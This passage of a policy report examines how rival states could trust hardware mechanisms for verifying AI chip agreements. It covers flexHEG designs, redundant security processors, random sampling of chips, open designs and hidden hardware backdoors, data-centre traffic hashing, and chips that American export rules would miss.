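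This plan depends on American companies giving their designs to Chinese reviewers, which US officials might forbid under the same export laws that created the mechanism. The earlier testing might also be less useful than Petrie and colleagues hope, because China would have no experience of its own with the system if only the United States and its allies had run it.

Aarne and Petrie (2025) explain in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the first systems would probably not be internationally trustworthy, because mechanisms that enforce unilateral export controls need to be trusted only by the enforcing government. They add that openness about what a mechanism does would still help sales, so companies have some reason to go further than the law requires.

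They also doubt that international scrutiny could easily make a commercial design trustworthy. Its security features may be so closely tied to the manufacturer's other technology that governments couldn't require competitors to copy them. Like CNAS, they expect that its engineers planned for attackers weaker than a state. Chip companies cut back on security testing to release products before their rivals, and buyers can't easily tell how secure a chip is.

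These technical reasons to care about a mechanism's origin have nothing to do with coercion. The chips would be just as weak against a government that wanted to cheat if every ally had adopted the American requirement willingly.

### Three routes to a design that rivals could accept

Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to start with an interim standard based on existing technology. They describe three routes to a permanent standard, and the body could combine them.

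The cheapest route is to build trust in an existing design. Reviewers from all sides would examine it, question any choice that looked suspicious and ask for changes. Aarne and Petrie think this would go better with components from non-profit, open-source security hardware projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. Only this route would keep most of a mechanism that allies had adopted under American pressure.

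The states could also design the device together from scratch, as Britain and Norway did with their warhead detector. Each participant would have to justify its choices to the others, so one that wanted to insert a weakness would need a convincing technical excuse. Petrie and colleagues warn that achieving very high physical security and developing good verification protocols could take several years. Negotiators with a two-year deadline could not wait that long, but they could start the joint design while using another method.

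If the states can't work together at all, each rival bloc could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and every output would have to pass through both. If the two disagreed, the device would lock. A backdoor in the American processor would then be useless without a matching one in the Chinese processor. Both would need protection from tampering, perhaps from two nested enclosures, one built by each bloc. Aarne and Petrie think the extra cost would be tolerable if, for instance, it raised the price of security from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost.

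With the redundant design, Brazil could trust the device without trusting either bloc, as long as it believed that the two were not colluding. But the scheme works best with only two blocs. A Dutch or Taiwanese processor would not reassure Beijing if Beijing regarded those governments as followers of Washington, which would be easier to believe because they gave in to American threats. The scheme also requires the United States to install Chinese security processors in its own data centres. Congress, which is debating tracking devices for exports to keep chips out of China, would find that hard to accept.

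Aarne and Petrie expect that engineers can check software and a processor's logic fairly thoroughly after someone else has designed them. Physical enclosures are harder to check because the science behind them is less mature, so they might need a joint design even if the rest came from Nvidia.

### Testing one device in a thousand

A good design doesn't help if the factory builds something else. Aarne and Petrie propose putting observers from each major bloc in the factories, sending chips at random to different testing sites, and assigning finished devices to customers at random so that nobody could arrange to receive a particular batch. They would also extensively test a small random sample of finished devices, for example 1 in 1,000.

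In the example, an attacker tries to slip 1,000 compromised devices past this last check. Each has a 0.999 chance of escaping the sample. The chance that all 1,000 escape is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The table applies the same formula to other cases.

| Compromised devices | 1 in 1,000 tested | 1 in 100 tested |
|---|---|---|
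| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | over 99.9% |

These figures assume that a test always recognises a compromised device. If it recognised only half of them, the 63% would fall to 39%. How much this matters depends on the treaty. A state breaking a limit on large training runs would need many compromised chips, so modest sampling would be a real deterrent. Other violations might need only a few compromised chips, which sampling would probably miss.

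Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, apply the same reasoning to records of a data centre's traffic. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there were. By the same formula, if 1,000 chips in a million were compromised, inspectors who tested 3,200 of the million would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one compromised chip.

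Sampling finds chips that differ from the approved design. If the design itself is flawed, every chip has the flaw, and a laboratory that compared a chip with the official drawings would report a match.

### Open designs and hidden flaws

Petrie and colleagues want flexHEG designs to be fully open source and auditable. If openness worked perfectly, a mechanism's origin would not matter, because Chinese engineers could read the design themselves. Beijing would not need to know whether Nvidia or a committee wrote it, or why the Netherlands required it.

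Aarne and Petrie think openness may not be enough, and cite two American encryption standards that anyone could read. People have speculated that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, deliberately weakened both. The cases turned out differently. The Data Encryption Standard, adopted by the US government in 1977, contained tables of numbers that the NSA had influenced without saying why. Around 1990, academics published a powerful new code-breaking technique and found that the tables resisted it unusually well, so the suspicion about the tables was wrong, though the standard's short key was a real weakness.

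The other standard, Dual_EC_DRBG, was a method of generating random numbers. In 2007, soon after the US standards agency published it, outside researchers showed that whoever had chosen its constants might be able to predict its output. The agency advised against using it only in 2013, after leaked NSA documents revived the suspicion.

Openness helped with Dual_EC_DRBG, because the people who gave the warning had read the published text. The older standard was published without the reasons for its design, which let a mistaken suspicion last for more than a decade. Aarne and Petrie's remedy addresses both problems by requiring designers to explain every choice to reviewers who distrust them. An ally that had copied American specifications to avoid a penalty could not provide those explanations, because it had not made the choices.

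A chip is also harder to inspect than a published standard. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys techniques for detecting interference between design and manufacture, concludes that no single one gives sufficient protection, and recommends layers of different defences. Cankaya and colleagues, citing that survey, point out that an update cannot repair this kind of hardware flaw once the chip is in use.

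Inspection can't rule out every hidden flaw, but a treaty may not need it to. Governments accept nuclear safeguards although inspectors can't see everything, because a cheater runs a serious risk of discovery. A state that planted a secret backdoor would run a similar risk, since a single discovery would discredit the whole system and that state's chip exports. The backdoor would also be less useful if other evidence, such as inspections or satellite images, could contradict its false reports.

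Publishing the design would help China more than Malaysia. Malaysia would learn more from seeing American and Chinese reviewers both approve it than from reading it.

### Checking the building instead of the chip

Cankaya and colleagues propose measuring data outside the chip, so that inspectors don't have to trust the chip itself. A device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world would compute hashes of all the traffic and send inspectors only the hashes, which are short codes that change if the data changes. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and require the owner to submit the matching data to a secure facility, where computers would check the data without revealing it to the inspectors.

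Optical splitters on the cable to the inspectors would let the owner see everything the inspectors received, so the two sides would not need a processor that both trusted. The device is meant to stop an owner from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work, so it could support a treaty on how states use chips. It would not show where every chip was, and someone would have to make sure no other cable left the building.

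*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, describes another system that needs no mutually trusted chips. In principle, engineers could add it to existing hardware with off-the-shelf parts, but it requires guards, access controls and inspections to make sure people install the equipment correctly.

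Both designs need less trust in chips but more access to buildings. Scher and Thiergart likewise argue that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, while most of the more technical methods need years of research. But a government that falls out with the inspecting body can keep its inspectors out, as Iran has done. Location pings would be less vulnerable to this, because outside servers could keep timing replies as long as the owner kept the chips connected.

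### Prototypes and paper designs

Engineers have so far demonstrated the simpler parts. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of the timing check exists for Nvidia's H100 chips, and that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing its own version, which uses servers Nvidia runs.

| Method | What exists | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Timing a chip's replies | Rudimentary H100 prototype; test with public servers | A server network that rival states jointly trust |
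| Identifying a chip by its hardware | Tee and Happel's small-scale proof of concept | Use on large numbers of chips |
| FlexHEG | Open-source projects for some components | The complete device, with an enclosure that can resist a state |
| Factory oversight | Ordinary testing by manufacturers | Observers and independent testing by several states |
| Hashing a data centre's traffic | Cankaya and colleagues' detailed specification | A working device |

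Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, so that entry could change soon. A flexHEG would take much longer. The timing test with public servers is useful evidence that outsiders can verify the distance limit themselves, but no government was trying to deceive the researchers. None of the prototypes shows that rival states could share control of keys or firmware, which is the hardest political problem in the first table.

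### Reusing export checks in a treaty

Avellar and Grunewald describe ten checks that the United States could introduce within about a year, from reviews of shipping documents to location pings. They argue that export enforcement could test methods that international AI agreements might need later, while benefiting the United States immediately. This is a reasonable case for learning how the technology behaves, because a treaty body would then have data on how often chips fail to reply for innocent reasons, which it could not get from theory.

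The institutions would be harder to reuse. Under the plan, the Commerce Department, an exporter or an auditor accredited by the department carries out each check. One proposal is for the department to pick chips at random and tell their owners to send them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. A treaty could use the same method but have the chips sent elsewhere, such as to the embassy of a neutral state. One advantage for a treaty is that an inspector holding the chip knows where it is without relying on a ping.

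Export checks also have to do less than treaty checks. Avellar and Grunewald count a check as useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even if a determined smuggler could still succeed. They acknowledge that most of their checks require some trust in the exporter or the chip's owner. Under a treaty, that owner might be a state company whose government is suspected of violating the treaty.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the measures in eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Seven of the eight include a registry of chip locations, and three include export controls on AI chips. The paper treats export controls as one way to keep new chips from reaching unmonitored places. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they do not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and they leave who would run the system to other researchers.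 The paper is therefore a good guide to which export checks a treaty could use, but not to whether China or Brazil would believe the results.

### Chips that an American-derived rule would miss

An American rule can't put a mechanism on a chip that Huawei designs and a Chinese factory makes.

Public figures give a poor idea of how many chips this would leave out. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research institute Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and attributes 1.12 million of them, about 5.5%, to owners in China. The count is by owner, so it doesn't separate Huawei's chips from Nvidia's. It is also hard to reconcile with the estimates CSIS cites, though the sources may count different things. CSIS analysts estimated that over 1 million downgraded Nvidia chips had reached China through grey markets, and Huawei has allegedly obtained more than 2 million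 chips from TSMC through front companies. None of these figures measures the yearly output of Chinese factories, which a treaty would need most, and Beijing has little reason to publish it while Washington is trying to reduce it.

Even the lowest of these figures is large enough to matter. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites and other methods can find most data centres with the computing power of 10,000 or more H100 chips if nobody deliberately conceals them, but do much worse with smaller ones. If the 1.12 million chips in China were each as powerful as an H100, they would fill 112 data centres of that size, or many more smaller ones that satellites would probably miss.

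Ordinary border checks wouldn't close the gap either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares AI chips with nuclear material. Both come from concentrated supply chains, but detectors can pick up nuclear material at a border because it is radioactive, while chips give off no such signal. Malaysia could import Chinese chips and install them beside American ones, and location pings would account only for the American ones.

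A treaty could extend its coverage by getting China to add a mechanism to its own chips, perhaps with the redundant parts that Aarne and Petrie describe. It could also use checks on data centres, since a device that hashes a data centre's traffic works with any brand of chip. Both would depend on China's continued consent. Petrie and colleagues accept that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave even a strict agreement by producing chips without the mechanism.
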